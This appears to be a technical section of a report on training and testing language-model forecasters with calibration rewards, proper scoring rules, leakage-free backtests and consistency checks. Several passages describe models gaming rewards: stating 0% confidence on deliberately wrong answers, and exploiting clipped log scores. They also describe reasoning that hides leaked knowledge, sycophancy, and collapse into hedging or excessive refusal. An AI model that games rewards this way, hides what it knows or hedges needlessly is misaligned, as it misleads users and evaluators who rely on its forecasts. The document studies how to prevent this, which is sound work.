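When developers train models on maths or factual questions, they usually give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A guess with a 30% chance of being right then gets an average reward of 0.3, while "I don't know" gets 0. The reward is also the same whether the model sounds confident or tentative, so it doesn't train the model to match its stated confidence to its accuracy.

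Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence $q$ along with each answer, and they subtract a Brier score from the reward. They call this *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards*, or RLCR. With $c$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

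$$p - \left[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\right] = p^2 - (p-q)^2$$

This is highest when $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average if the model states 60%, but 0.20 if it states 100%.

The reward needs both terms. With the Brier term alone, a model could give an answer it knows to be wrong, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score of 0, while an honest 60% answer would average −0.24. If developers replace the Brier score with the logarithmic score, the deliberately wrong answer still scores higher even with the first term in place, because it gets 0 while the honest 60% answer averages 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073. Yes-or-no forecasts don't have this problem because the probability is the whole answer, so the model can't choose something sure to be wrong. For these forecasts,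 developers can use either score on its own.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They measured *calibration error* by sorting answers into ten bands of stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy:

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on six unfamiliar sets of questions |
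|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward of 1 or 0 | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. Prompting the conventionally trained model to analyse its own uncertainty helped much less, reducing its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

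The last column, which covers unfamiliar questions, matters most for a forecasting assistant. After RLCR, the model's confidence on these questions was still off by about 21 percentage points on average. The model had about half the error it had before training, but far more than the 3 points on the questions it had trained for.

### Training on events that have already happened

A forecast has no right answer until the event happens or fails to happen, and waiting for outcomes would make training very slow. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (August 2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, therefore use recent events whose outcomes are known to the developer but not to the model. The procedure comes from an earlier paper, *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, January 2026), and has five steps:

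1. Build a question from the news. Software reads articles up to a cutoff date and writes a yes-or-no question about something later. One question with a cutoff of 15 January 2026 asked whether the Trump administration would announce the end or suspension of its 50% tariffs on Indian goods before 1 March.
2. Hide everything after the cutoff. The model sees only articles published by then. A separate model, which never sees the forecasts, reads later articles and records the outcome. The developers discard unclear cases.
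3. Sample eight forecasts. Language models choose their words partly at random, so eight attempts at one question produce different reasoning and different probabilities.
4. Score each forecast against the outcome with a proper scoring rule.
5. Reinforce the forecasts that scored above the group's average, and make the others less likely.

The amount of reinforcement depends on the *advantage*. If $S(p_i, y)$ is the reward for forecast $p_i$ when the outcome is $y$, then

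$$A_i = S(p_i, y) - \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} S(p_j, y)$$

Suppose the question is whether a peg will break, and the model says 2% four times, 10% three times and 40% once. With the logarithmic score as the reward, the advantages are:

| Forecast | If the peg breaks | If it holds | Average if such pegs break 11% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.98 | +0.09 | −0.02 |
| 10% | +0.63 | +0.01 | +0.08 |
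| 40% | +2.02 | −0.40 | −0.13 |

When the true chance of a break is 10%, a 10% forecast scores best on average over many similar questions. In any single year, though, a 40% forecast scores better if a break occurs and a 2% forecast if none does. The model never sees the true probability, so it needs many outcomes to learn from.

#### A division that teaches overconfidence

The standard version of this algorithm, called GRPO, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This is harmless for many maths problems but distorts forecasts. In the peg example, the rewards vary about seven times as much when the peg breaks as when it holds, so the division shrinks the advantages far more when it breaks. The 2% forecast then gets the highest average advantage (+0.43, against +0.11 for the 10% forecast), even though the true chance is 11%.

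Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this effect when they trained a small model to predict the results of gene experiments. Calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. Accuracy was almost the same (67% and 68%), so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, saw the same pattern with forecasts of world events. Turtel and colleagues leave the division out.

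### Five scoring rules compared

Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, five times on the same 7,076 questions, changing only the scoring rule, and tested each version on 965 others. The rules were the logarithmic score, the Brier score, the *spherical score*, which divides $p$, the probability given to the actual outcome, by $\sqrt{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$, and two *beta scores*. Beta(2,8) gives extra weight to low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) to those near 50%. All five rules are proper, so in theory each should lead to the same honest forecast.

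| Reward | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.110 | 0.186 |
| Logarithmic | **0.043** | 0.165 |
| Brier | 0.057 | **0.165** |
| Spherical | 0.054 | 0.168 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.045 | 0.168 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.095 | 0.173 |

Every reward helped, and four of them cut calibration error by about half or more. The ranking among those four is less certain, because training involves chance and the main comparison ran each reward only once. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the two best-known rewards three times each, calibration error averaged 0.043 for the logarithmic reward and 0.066 for the Brier reward. However, the worst logarithmic run (0.063) had a higher error than the best Brier run (0.059). The Brier-trained model also wrote more than twice as much reasoning per forecast, so the two models used different amounts of computing.

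#### What a 1% forecast costs when the event happens

The rules differ most in how they treat a forecaster who thought an event nearly impossible and then saw it happen. For a forecast of 1%, the penalties are:

- Logarithmic: $-\ln 0.01 = 4.61$
- Brier: $(1 - 0.01)^2 = 0.980$
- Spherical: $1 - 0.01/\sqrt{0.01^2 + 0.99^2} = 0.990$
- Beta: $\int_{0.01}^{1}(1-x)\,w(x)\,dx$, where $w$ is the rule's weight at each probability. For Beta(2,8), $w(x) = 72x(1-x)^7$ and the penalty is 0.797. For Beta(8,8) it is 0.500.

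The scales aren't comparable with each other, so the useful comparison is along each row:

| Reward | Penalty for 10% | Penalty for 1% | Penalty for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 2.30 | 4.61 | 6.91 |
| Brier | 0.810 | 0.980 | 0.998 |
| Spherical | 0.890 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.589 | 0.797 | 0.800 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

If the event happens, lowering the forecast from 10% to 1% doubles the logarithmic penalty, raises the Brier penalty by about a fifth and leaves the Beta(8,8) penalty unchanged to three decimal places. That may be why Beta(8,8) improved calibration so little. Only the logarithmic penalty keeps rising substantially as the forecast falls below 1%.

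Turtel and colleagues clip every probability to between 0.001 and 0.999 before computing its log score, because an infinite penalty would wreck the training. If an event happens, the penalty for having given it a 1% chance is still 4.61, but the penalty for having given it a one-in-a-million chance is 6.9 instead of 13.8. The model therefore can't learn from its rewards that calling an event impossible is worse than giving it a one-in-a-thousand chance.

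A slightly different floor, which raises only the probability of the outcome that happened, does more damage. Ye and colleagues prove that the score is then no longer proper. Suppose the floor is 0.001 and an event has a true chance of 0.05%. A forecaster who states zero gets no penalty if the event doesn't happen and a penalty of at most 6.9 if it does, which is better on average than stating 0.05%. With this floor, stating zero has a lower average penalty than stating the true chance for any chance up to about 0.27%. That teaches the model to break Cromwell's rule against probabilities of zero. The Brier score needs no floor, and Ye and colleagues use it for their main training.

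### Why such training may not teach a model to expect regime change

Turtel and colleagues' questions come from news between July 2024 and January 2026 and have horizons of 7 to 90 days. If the chance of change is 5% a year, as assumed earlier, 7 to 89 of the 7,076 training questions would include a change between forecast and outcome. The rest would reward a model for assuming that nothing changes.

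The reward for handling those few cases well is also tiny at short horizons. In the earlier example of a peg with no warning signs, a forecast that ignores regime change gives a 2% chance of a break within a year when the true figure is 3%. That error worsens the average logarithmic score by 0.002. At ten years, the same mistake gives 18% instead of 37% and worsens the score by 0.10, about 45 times as much. A model trained on horizons of up to 90 days gets almost no training signal from these larger long-horizon errors, and a developer who wants ten-year outcomes for recent questions has to wait ten years.

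The questions also share causes. One tariff decision can settle questions about trade, inflation, share prices and elections. If 7,076 questions came in groups of 100, with a correlation of only 0.1 between outcomes in the same group, they would contain about as much information on how often events happen as 650 independent questions. The problem is worse for regime changes, because 50 affected questions might all reflect a single change. A model trained on them could learn a lot about tariffs in 2025 but very little about how often regimes change, or it could learn to expect upheaval everywhere because its one example was dramatic.

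#### What the model probably learns instead

Only 27% of the training questions resolved as yes, and the trained models made many more low forecasts than the untrained one. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to divide each improvement into less bias (forecasts being systematically too high or too low), better information about which events would happen, and less random noise. With the logarithmic reward, about 60% of the estimated improvement came from reducing bias and only 13% from better information. With the Brier reward, the shares were 58% and 37%.

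Ye and colleagues found similar evidence when they had their trained and untrained models forecast from the question alone. The trained model's Brier score was still better by 0.035, more than half of its 0.058 advantage when both models read the same news articles. The trained model seems to have learned a good default for this type of question.

A good default is useful while the regime lasts. But suppose a model's forecasts average 27%, and 45% of the events happen in a more turbulent period. Unless the model raises its forecasts in response to the news, its calibration error will be at least 0.18, worse than GPT-OSS-120B's 0.110 before training.

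#### How far calibration has carried over so far

Turtel and colleagues don't say whether their 965 test questions came later than the training questions, but two other studies tested on a later period. *Future-as-Label* trained Qwen3-32B on forecasts dated July 2024 to January 2025 and tested it on forecasts from February 2025 onwards. Calibration error fell from 0.173 to 0.060 on 500 questions built the same way as the training set, and from 0.218 to 0.104 on 293 questions written by people for Metaculus. The test period began 12 days after a new US president took office, so the policy regime may well have changed for some questions, but the paper doesn't report separate scores for those.

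Ye and colleagues trained a model on events from August 2025 to February 2026 and tested it on events from March to May 2026. Training lowered its Brier score, which adds up the errors for every possible answer and so can reach 2, from 0.731 to 0.626. Training the same base model with OpenForecaster, an earlier method, improved its score on one benchmark but worsened it on the other (from 0.731 to 0.765), although the latter difference was within the margin of error.

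So the gains can last at least a few months, but nobody has shown that they last through a large break. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists calibration under changed conditions among the problems still to be worked on.

### Possible remedies

The remedy closest to existing practice is to train the model to forecast the same event on several dates. Ye and colleagues turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasts this way, each using only the news available on its date. Compared with training on one date per event, the Brier score improved from 0.668 to 0.626, and the gain was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. Training on several dates may help a model learn how much to revise its forecasts as news arrives. But it adds no new regimes, because there are still only 1,028 outcomes.

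Researchers have tested three other remedies, but on tasks other than forecasting through a regime change. Two more are mostly proposals.

#### Rewards on whole distributions

Training on yes-or-no questions says nothing about how bad an outcome could get, and the errors in the epidemic forecasts described earlier were mostly in the upper tail. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, instead treat several numerical predictions for the same question as one forecast distribution. Their reward for $K$ predictions $x_1, \dots, x_K$ is the negative of the CRPS:

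$$R = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}|x_k - y| + \frac{1}{2K^2}\sum_{k}\sum_{l}|x_k - x_l|$$

The first term rewards predictions near the outcome $y$, and the second rewards spread. Each prediction's credit is how much the total would fall without it. If the outcome is 5 and the predictions are 3, 4 and 8, the 4 and the 8 each get 0.36, and the 3 gets 0.11. The 8 is three times as far from the outcome as the 4, but it gets equal credit because it is the only prediction above the outcome.

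For the peg, rewarding each prediction separately by its squared error would pull them all towards the mean of 8.44. Rewarding the whole set together favours a mix of 8s and 12s in about the right proportions.

Park and colleagues' method gave better calibration and lower errors than separate rewards did in predicting the speed and memory use of computer programs and the properties of molecules. On artificial data, it also followed the pattern better than other ways of training a language model when inputs went beyond the training range, though a specialised statistical model had lower errors. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) uses a similar reward for forecasts of program speed. None of these tests involved world events, and the reward can't make up for experience missing from the data. For example, if no peg broke during training, a model that always predicts 8 gets a perfect score.

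A related method, from *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026), trains a model to give several answers, each with its own probability. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier score of the stated probabilities. In medical diagnosis, the average number of correct answers in a set of three rose to 0.77, from 0.65 when a single-answer model was sampled three times. But the accuracy of the top answer fell from 55% to 43%. A forecaster trained this way might be better at listing outcomes such as a switch to the dollar, though its main forecast might be less accurate.

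#### Simulated worlds and older history

Developers could also train on simulated worlds like those in ForecastBench-Sim, which can supply thousands of independent regime changes with known probabilities. It is unknown whether this training would improve forecasts of real events.

The main danger is that the model learns how often regimes change in the simulator and applies that rate to real ones. Suppose half the simulated pegs are in trouble, compared with 5% of real ones. In the earlier calculation, a doubling of reserve losses raised the chance of trouble from 5% to 24%. A model that had learned the simulator's rate would raise it from 50% to 86%. Developers would have to match the real rate, which is uncertain, or state a rate in each prompt and vary it so that the model learns to use the one it is given.

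History contains real regime changes, but a model trained on recent text has already learned how they ended. A developer can remove later articles from the prompt, but not what the model learned in training about the 2008 financial crisis. *Future-as-Label* therefore uses only events that ended after its model's training cutoff. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes getting around this limit by using older events that models recall poorly and by inventing counterfactual ones.

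The first proposal, keeping only events the model recalls poorly, would remove many of the regime changes the developer wanted, because major regime changes are famous and models remember famous events best. Obscure ones, such as a small country's devaluation in the 1970s, might remain. The developer could instead train a model from scratch on text from before a chosen date, but that is expensive, and older text is much scarcer.

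#### Rewards for abstaining

A reward can also give a model a reason to say "I don't know." *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a reward that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer, where $t$ is the confidence the user requires. If $t$ is 80%, a wrong answer loses 4 points. Answering then gains 0.5 points on average at 90% confidence and loses 0.5 at 70%, so the model should answer only when its confidence is above 80%.

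Putting a random threshold in the prompt for each training question worked badly. The threshold largely failed to change the model's behavior, and the model refused too often even when the prompt set no penalty for mistakes. Asking the model to state its confidence worked better. Averaged over all thresholds, the reward becomes $2qc - q^2$, which is equivalent to the RLCR formula. After training only on maths, the small model was about as well calibrated on factual questions as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer of them correctly.

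Abstaining is a poor fit for most forecasts. If the peg has an 89% chance of holding, a model that answers only when it is at least 80% confident would tell the importer that the peg will hold, and one with a 90% threshold would decline to answer. Either way, the importer doesn't learn of the 11% chance that it will break, which they need to know. A reward for abstaining suits only questions to which the model can't honestly assign a probability, such as one about a peg that has already broken.

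#### Rewards that separate pressure from evidence

A model can learn to resist pressure from users by never changing its answers, but it would then also ignore news that a regime has changed. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, try to prevent this by rewarding resistance to pressure and responsiveness to evidence separately. For each question, they write two sets of evidence that support opposite conclusions and record the model's answer to each without pressure. They then add a user who claims authority and always pushes the same conclusion.

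The reward has up to five parts. It favours answers that stay close to the answer given without pressure, follow the supplied evidence, and switch sides when the evidence does. It penalizes hedging and agreement with the user's opinion. On factual questions, it also includes a term for correctness. Because the comparison answer changes with the evidence, a model can't score well by always giving the same reply.

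In a separate test where the user suggested a wrong answer, the rate of sycophantic replies fell by 16 to 17 points in all five models. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it fell from 71.5% to 55.0%, which is still more than half. Other kinds of sycophancy, such as accepting a misleading premise, didn't decrease.

Mohsin and colleagues used a language classifier to judge whether two answers contradict each other. The classifier would probably miss a small drift in a probability, so a version for forecasting could compare the probabilities directly. It would reward the assistant for keeping its forecast when faced only with pressure and for moving it when official figures change. The developer would need to know how far each piece of evidence should move the forecast, and could get this from simulated worlds.

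### The risk of hedging everywhere

Several of these methods can produce a model that avoids committing to an answer. In Mohsin and colleagues' early runs, by step 400 the answers had shrunk to fewer than 60 tokens and were mostly short hedges. They prevented this by first training the model on full, evidence-based answers and then limiting how far it could move away from them. They also penalized hedging. Without that penalty, their measure of hedging and empty agreement rose from zero to 0.29, while resistance to pressure barely changed.

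Their penalty relies partly on a list of non-committal phrases, which would be risky in a forecasting assistant. It could penalize a precise forecast like "there is an 11% chance that the peg could break" along with the vague "the peg could break", and the model might then learn to predict that the peg will hold. A developer should instead penalize forecasts that omit a probability, and use the scoring rule to evaluate the probabilities given.

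Choosing between trained models by calibration error alone also rewards hedging. On Turtel and colleagues' test questions, 28.5% of which resolved as yes, a program that answered 27% every time would have a calibration error of only 0.015, lower than that of any of their trained models. Its Brier score would be 0.204, worse than even the untrained model's 0.186, because it gives likely and unlikely events the same probability.

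Suppose 10% of currency pegs break, and a model sees only their exchange rates, which don't show which pegs are in trouble. The honest forecast is then 10% for every peg, and a proper scoring rule will favour it. Penalizing the model for caution would only teach it to invent differences between the pegs. It could find real differences if it were also given figures for each country's foreign reserves.

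## Testing whether the assistant's uncertainty is honest

Developers often test forecasters the way they train them, on past events with everything after a cutoff date hidden. Such a *backtest* gives results within hours, whereas the importer's question takes a year to settle, and by then the developer has probably replaced the model. But the score means little if the model has already been exposed to the outcomes.

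### Outcomes that leak into the test

The choice of questions can reveal the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" A tester in 2025 might include it because the answer is already known. But she would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows the year is 2025 can infer that the answer must be no.

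Software that writes questions from news articles creates a different problem, because journalists mostly report things that happened. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on such questions and gave it no articles to read. On one set of four-option questions, it reached up to 80% accuracy, compared with 25% for random guessing.

This way of writing questions also tends to leave out regime changes. If a company closes in early 2025, journalists soon stop writing about it. The software is then unlikely to produce a question about the company's third-quarter revenue, although someone in 2024 could reasonably have asked one, and the answer is zero.

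Search engines also leak later information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, because the engine ranks old pages using later information. Some pages also carry the wrong date. One result dated January 2024 mentioned a Nobel Prize announced that October.

Finally, the model may have learned the outcome in training, and a developer's stated cutoff date is only a rough guide to what it knows. Each safeguard has a price:

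| Leak | Safeguard | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The question's presence in the test reveals the answer | Keep only questions for which the tester could already verify every possible answer | Fewer questions, especially with long horizons |
| Questions written from the news favour things that happened | Write them from a fixed list, such as every peg in the world | More work, and many uneventful questions |
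| Search results contain later information | Search a dated archive with an older or simpler method | Worse search, so the score may understate the assistant's ability |
| The model learned the outcome in training | Use only events after the model's release | Few months of events, and only short horizons |

A safety margin around the cutoff works only if it starts from the right date. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six models on 3,000 prediction-market questions and left out those that resolved in the first half of 2025. They counted everything from 30 June 2025 onwards as unknown to all the models. But they list Claude Sonnet 4.6's cutoff as January 2026, so that model may have seen some of the answers.

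#### Telling the model to forget

Telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date does not reliably work, though it would be much easier. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found that models given this instruction kept an advantage on questions from before their cutoff, even when their written reasoning seemed to obey it.

*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) checks whether models ignore knowledge they are told not to use. Three open models were given the latest US interest rate, growth and inflation figures and asked for a forecast one year ahead. The prompt told them not to use any other knowledge from the three years before the forecast date or from any time after it. One version of the prompt gave the real date, such as 15 November 2008. The other gave the same figures but changed the date to 15 February 2030. A model that followed the instruction should produce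 about the same forecasts for both.

None of the three models passed. Their forecasts with the real date and with the 2030 date differed most visibly around the 2007–09 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. In November 2008, growth was 0.8%, inflation 3.7% and the interest rate 1%. The models mostly treated those figures as the start of a recession when given the real date, but focused more on the risk of inflation when the date was 2030. DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning for the real date often seemed sensible and mentioned no later events, so a reviewer who read only that reasoning would have had no reason to suspect a leak.

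In a second test, Eliseev and Seleznev moved the ban up to the forecast date itself. A mismatch in this test can also mean that the model has background information about a real date, such as recent policy decisions, that it won't have when it forecasts the actual future. All three models failed this test too.

Each test took about 48,000 answers per model. Even a pass wouldn't prove that the model is clean. A failure isn't conclusive either, because a model may react to the date for some other reason. For example, Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the month in the prompt, though the mismatch remained after Eliseev and Seleznev allowed for this variation.

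A high backtest score on the 2008 crisis therefore shows little about how an assistant would handle the next one.

### Why scoring only the disasters rewards alarmists

An obvious way to test an assistant on regime changes is to collect famous ones and see whether it gave them a high probability. Suppose 10 out of 100 pegs break. One forecaster gave every peg a 10% chance of breaking, and another gave every peg 90%:

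| Forecaster | Brier score on the 10 pegs that broke | Brier score on all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% for every peg | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 90% for every peg | 0.01 | 0.73 |

If people judge forecasters only after a catastrophe, always predicting catastrophe becomes a good strategy. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) is named after this problem.

The problem also affects forecasts of whole distributions. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They compared the best possible forecaster with one who gave the same long-run distribution every time and an "extremist", who took the best possible forecast and added 2.5 to it:

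| Forecaster | CRPS on all outcomes | CRPS on the highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | **0.46** | 0.96 |
| Same distribution every time | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | **0.79** |

A proper scoring rule stops being proper when the tester applies it only to extreme outcomes. Someone who wants to emphasise extremes can instead keep every case and give more weight to the high thresholds:

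$$\text{weighted CRPS} = \int w(x)\left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}\right)^2 dx$$

Here $w(x)$ is the weight on each threshold $x$, chosen in advance. With all the weight on thresholds in the top 5%, the best possible forecaster again scored best (0.018), barely ahead of the one who never varied (0.019), while the extremist scored 0.575. In further simulations, the ordinary logarithmic score on all cases was often at least as good as the weighted score at identifying the better forecaster, so a developer may not need the weights.

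#### Choosing the cases in advance

The tester should choose cases using only what was visible on the forecast date. For pegs, that could work as follows:

1. List every currency peg in existence on 1 January.
2. Sort them by the signs visible that day, such as whether the monthly loss of reserves has doubled.
3. Draw cases at random from each group, and write down what will count as a break.
4. Collect the forecasts, then wait for the outcomes.
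5. Report the score for each group and for the whole list.

The sample will then contain quiet pegs and pegs that lost reserves but survived. A collection of famous crises has neither, so it can't reveal false alarms. The earlier objection to Stevanović's test years, 1979 and 2021, was similar. It is also safe to group the results by forecast, for example by checking how many of the pegs given a 5% to 15% chance of breaking did break.

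Each score also needs a simple baseline. Li and colleagues used a program that gave every question the sample's average rate of yes answers, which earned a Brier score of about 0.216. The four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.234, which was worse than the program, even though the program used no information about the individual questions. The models couldn't search, and the program had the unfair advantage of knowing the average outcome. Still, the baseline makes the Claude models' scores look much less impressive.

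### How many questions a test needs

Suppose 10% of events of some kind happen. One forecaster always gives them 10% and another always gives them 2%. The table shows how much worse the 2% forecaster does on each question:

| | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Extra penalty if the event happens | 0.1504 | 1.609 |
| Extra penalty if it doesn't | −0.0096 | −0.085 |
| Average extra penalty, $\mu$ | 0.0064 | 0.084 |
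| Standard deviation, $\sigma$ | 0.048 | 0.508 |
| Questions needed | 225 | 145 |

On most questions the event doesn't happen and the 2% forecaster does slightly better. The average of $n$ independent questions has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. For the average gap to equal two standard errors, the test needs

$$n = \left(\frac{2\sigma}{\mu}\right)^2$$

which gives $(2 \times 0.048/0.0064)^2 = 225$ for the Brier score and about 145 for the logarithmic score.

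Even then, the measured gap will fall below two standard errors about half the time by chance. For an 80% chance of a clear result, the tester needs about twice as many questions, or roughly 450 and 290.

Those figures assume independent questions, but a regime change affects many questions at once. If questions come in groups of $m$ and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the number of questions needed grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With the groups of 100 and the correlation of 0.1 assumed earlier for training questions, that factor is 10.9, so 225 questions become about 2,450. Adding questions to the same groups soon stops helping, because at that correlation a group of any size is worth at most ten independent questions. The tester therefore needs at least 23 groups, which in practice means 23 separate episodes, such as different countries' crises in different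 years.

#### Why the top of a leaderboard can mislead

A reckless forecaster can also win when outcomes share a cause. In a toy example from Paleka and colleagues, a hidden coin toss decides whether a long series of later tosses will land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. The honest forecast for each later toss is 50%, which gives an average logarithmic score of 0.69 (lower is better). A forecaster who always gives heads a two-thirds chance scores 0.64 if the hidden toss favors heads and 0.87 if it favors tails, for a worse average of 0.75. But if one entrant always gives heads a two-thirds chance and another always gives tails a two-thirds chance, one of them will beat the honest forecaster whichever way the hidden toss lands.

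Suppose many currency pegs face the same pressure, with a 24% chance that all of them are in trouble. An honest model gives each peg an 11% chance of breaking, while a model that ignores regime change gives each 2%. About three times in four the trouble doesn't come, and then the model that ignores regime change will probably win the forecasting tournament.

Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several periods. Both the forecast dates and the outcome dates have to differ, so that no single hidden event affects every period. Checking the assistant in a simulator such as ForecastBench-Sim takes fewer resources.

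### Tests that need no outcome

It takes ten years to check a ten-year forecast against results, but comparing an assistant's answers with each other can reveal some mistakes immediately.

#### Related questions

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested models with ten rules of probability. The tester asks each question in a separate conversation, so that the model can't adjust one answer to fit another. Four of the rules, applied to the peg, are:

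| Rule | What the tester asks | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | Will the peg break? Will it hold? | 11% and 95% |
| A narrower event can't be likelier than a wider one | Will it break within 6 months? Within 12? | 12% and 11% |
| Rewording changes nothing | Will it break? Will the central bank abandon it? | 11% and 18% |
| The parts must add up to the whole | How likely is trouble? A break with trouble? Without it? A break overall? | 24%, 40%, 2% and 4% |

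The last rule is the two-regime formula used throughout the peg example. The first three answers imply 11%, so a model that then forecasts 4% has left out a risk included in its earlier answers.

No model gives exactly the same number twice, so the tester has to decide how much inconsistency to allow. Paleka and colleagues measure it by the profit a trader could lock in by betting against the forecasts. For an event given probability $a$ and its opposite given probability $b$, the profit is

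$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)b}\right)$$

A value of 0.01 or more counts as a failure, which is roughly the value for answers of 50% and 60%. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%. Answers of 50% and 56% add up to 106%, as do answers of 11% and 95%, but the first pair passes with a value of 0.004 and the second fails with 0.013.

On questions whose outcomes were already known, the more consistent models also tended to be more accurate. For some rules, including those about conditional probabilities, the correlation with the Brier score was above 0.9, while other rules gave little information about accuracy. The models date from 2024, and the finding may not hold for newer ones.

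But consistency is a poor training target. When the researchers built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to satisfy some consistency rules, it improved on those rules but not on others, and its forecasts became no more accurate. A model that gives the peg a 2% chance of breaking in either regime passes every check in the table and is still badly wrong.

#### Changes of forecast

If an assistant's 11% forecasts typically rise to 15% a month later, it should have forecast 15% from the start. An honest forecast already includes everything the forecaster expects to learn, so the average of the possible next forecasts equals the present one. Statisticians call this the *martingale property*.

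Next month's reserve figure has a 37% chance of raising the forecast for the importer's peg to 20.5% and a 63% chance of lowering it to 5.6%. The expected forecast is $0.37 \times 20.5 + 0.63 \times 5.6 = 11.1\%$, the same as today's.

*Martingale Score* (2025) turns the property into a test of language models. As *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) sets it out, the tester collects many pairs of successive forecasts and fits a line to the changes:

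$$b_{\text{next}} - b = \beta_0 + \beta_1 b + \varepsilon$$

Here $b$ is the first forecast and $\varepsilon$ is the part the line doesn't explain. The slope $\beta_1$ should be zero. A positive slope, which the paper calls entrenchment, means that high forecasts tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, whatever the news. A negative slope suggests over-reaction, where forecasts move too far and then move back. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports that language models have failed tests of the property in controlled experiments on artificial data.

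Random variation can produce a negative slope by itself, because a forecast that is too high by chance will usually be lower next time. The tester can reduce this effect by averaging several runs for each forecast.

Testers must also keep resolved questions in the data. An honest forecast that a currency peg will break by December should gradually fall as months pass without a break. Across many pegs, the few that break balance this decline because their forecasts jump to 100%. A tester who leaves out the broken pegs will see a steady decline and wrongly conclude that the assistant's initial forecasts were too high.

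#### Pressure from the user

Earlier sections described how far models give way to users. A developer can check an assistant for this by running the same question in four versions:

| Version | What the user adds | Correct forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Nothing | 11% |
| Pressure | "Everyone in my trade says it's safe" | About 11% |
| Evidence | An official figure showing a loss of 3.2 billion last month | About 6% |
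| Both | The official figure, and "so it's certain to hold" | About 6% |

The evidence versions reveal whether a model passes the pressure test only because it never changes its forecast. The tester should run each version several times, because forecasts vary from run to run. If their standard deviation is three percentage points, the difference between two averages of ten runs has a standard error of about 1.3 points. A fall in the average from 11% to 7% under pressure would then be unlikely to be due to chance.

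### Scoring how the assistant warns the user

An accurate probability doesn't help much if the answer hides it or surrounds it with pointless warnings. A reviewer can grade the wording separately from the probability, using cases the tester has already sorted. In a *warning case*, there is evidence of a regime change that would alter the user's decision, by the rule given earlier. In a *quiet case*, there is no such evidence.

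| What the answer contains | Warning case | Quiet case |
|---|---|---|
| A probability for a defined event by a stated date | +2 | +2 |
| Only words such as "very unlikely" | −2 | −2 |
| A warning that the pattern may have changed, with a cause | +1 | −2 |
| A general caveat that would fit any forecast | −1 | −1 |
| A forecast for each regime that agrees with the combined one | +1 | 0 |
| A future figure to watch, with the level that matters | +1 | 0 |

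Of the two sample answers to the importer given earlier, the poor one scores −2 on this sheet and the better one scores +5.

The points for warnings are based on the importer's costs. At an 11% risk, failing to buy protection for 320,000 costs 120,000 on average. Buying it for a peg with only a 2% risk wastes 240,000 on average. A needless warning that leads to a purchase is therefore twice as expensive as a missed one, so it loses two points on the sheet, while a missed warning only forgoes one. For a user with different costs, missed warnings could be the more expensive mistake. The developer should report the averages for warning cases and quiet cases separately. Otherwise, a model that never warns could score well because most cases are quiet.

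The reviewer should ignore what happened afterwards. If the evidence justified a warning and the peg held anyway, the warning was still right.

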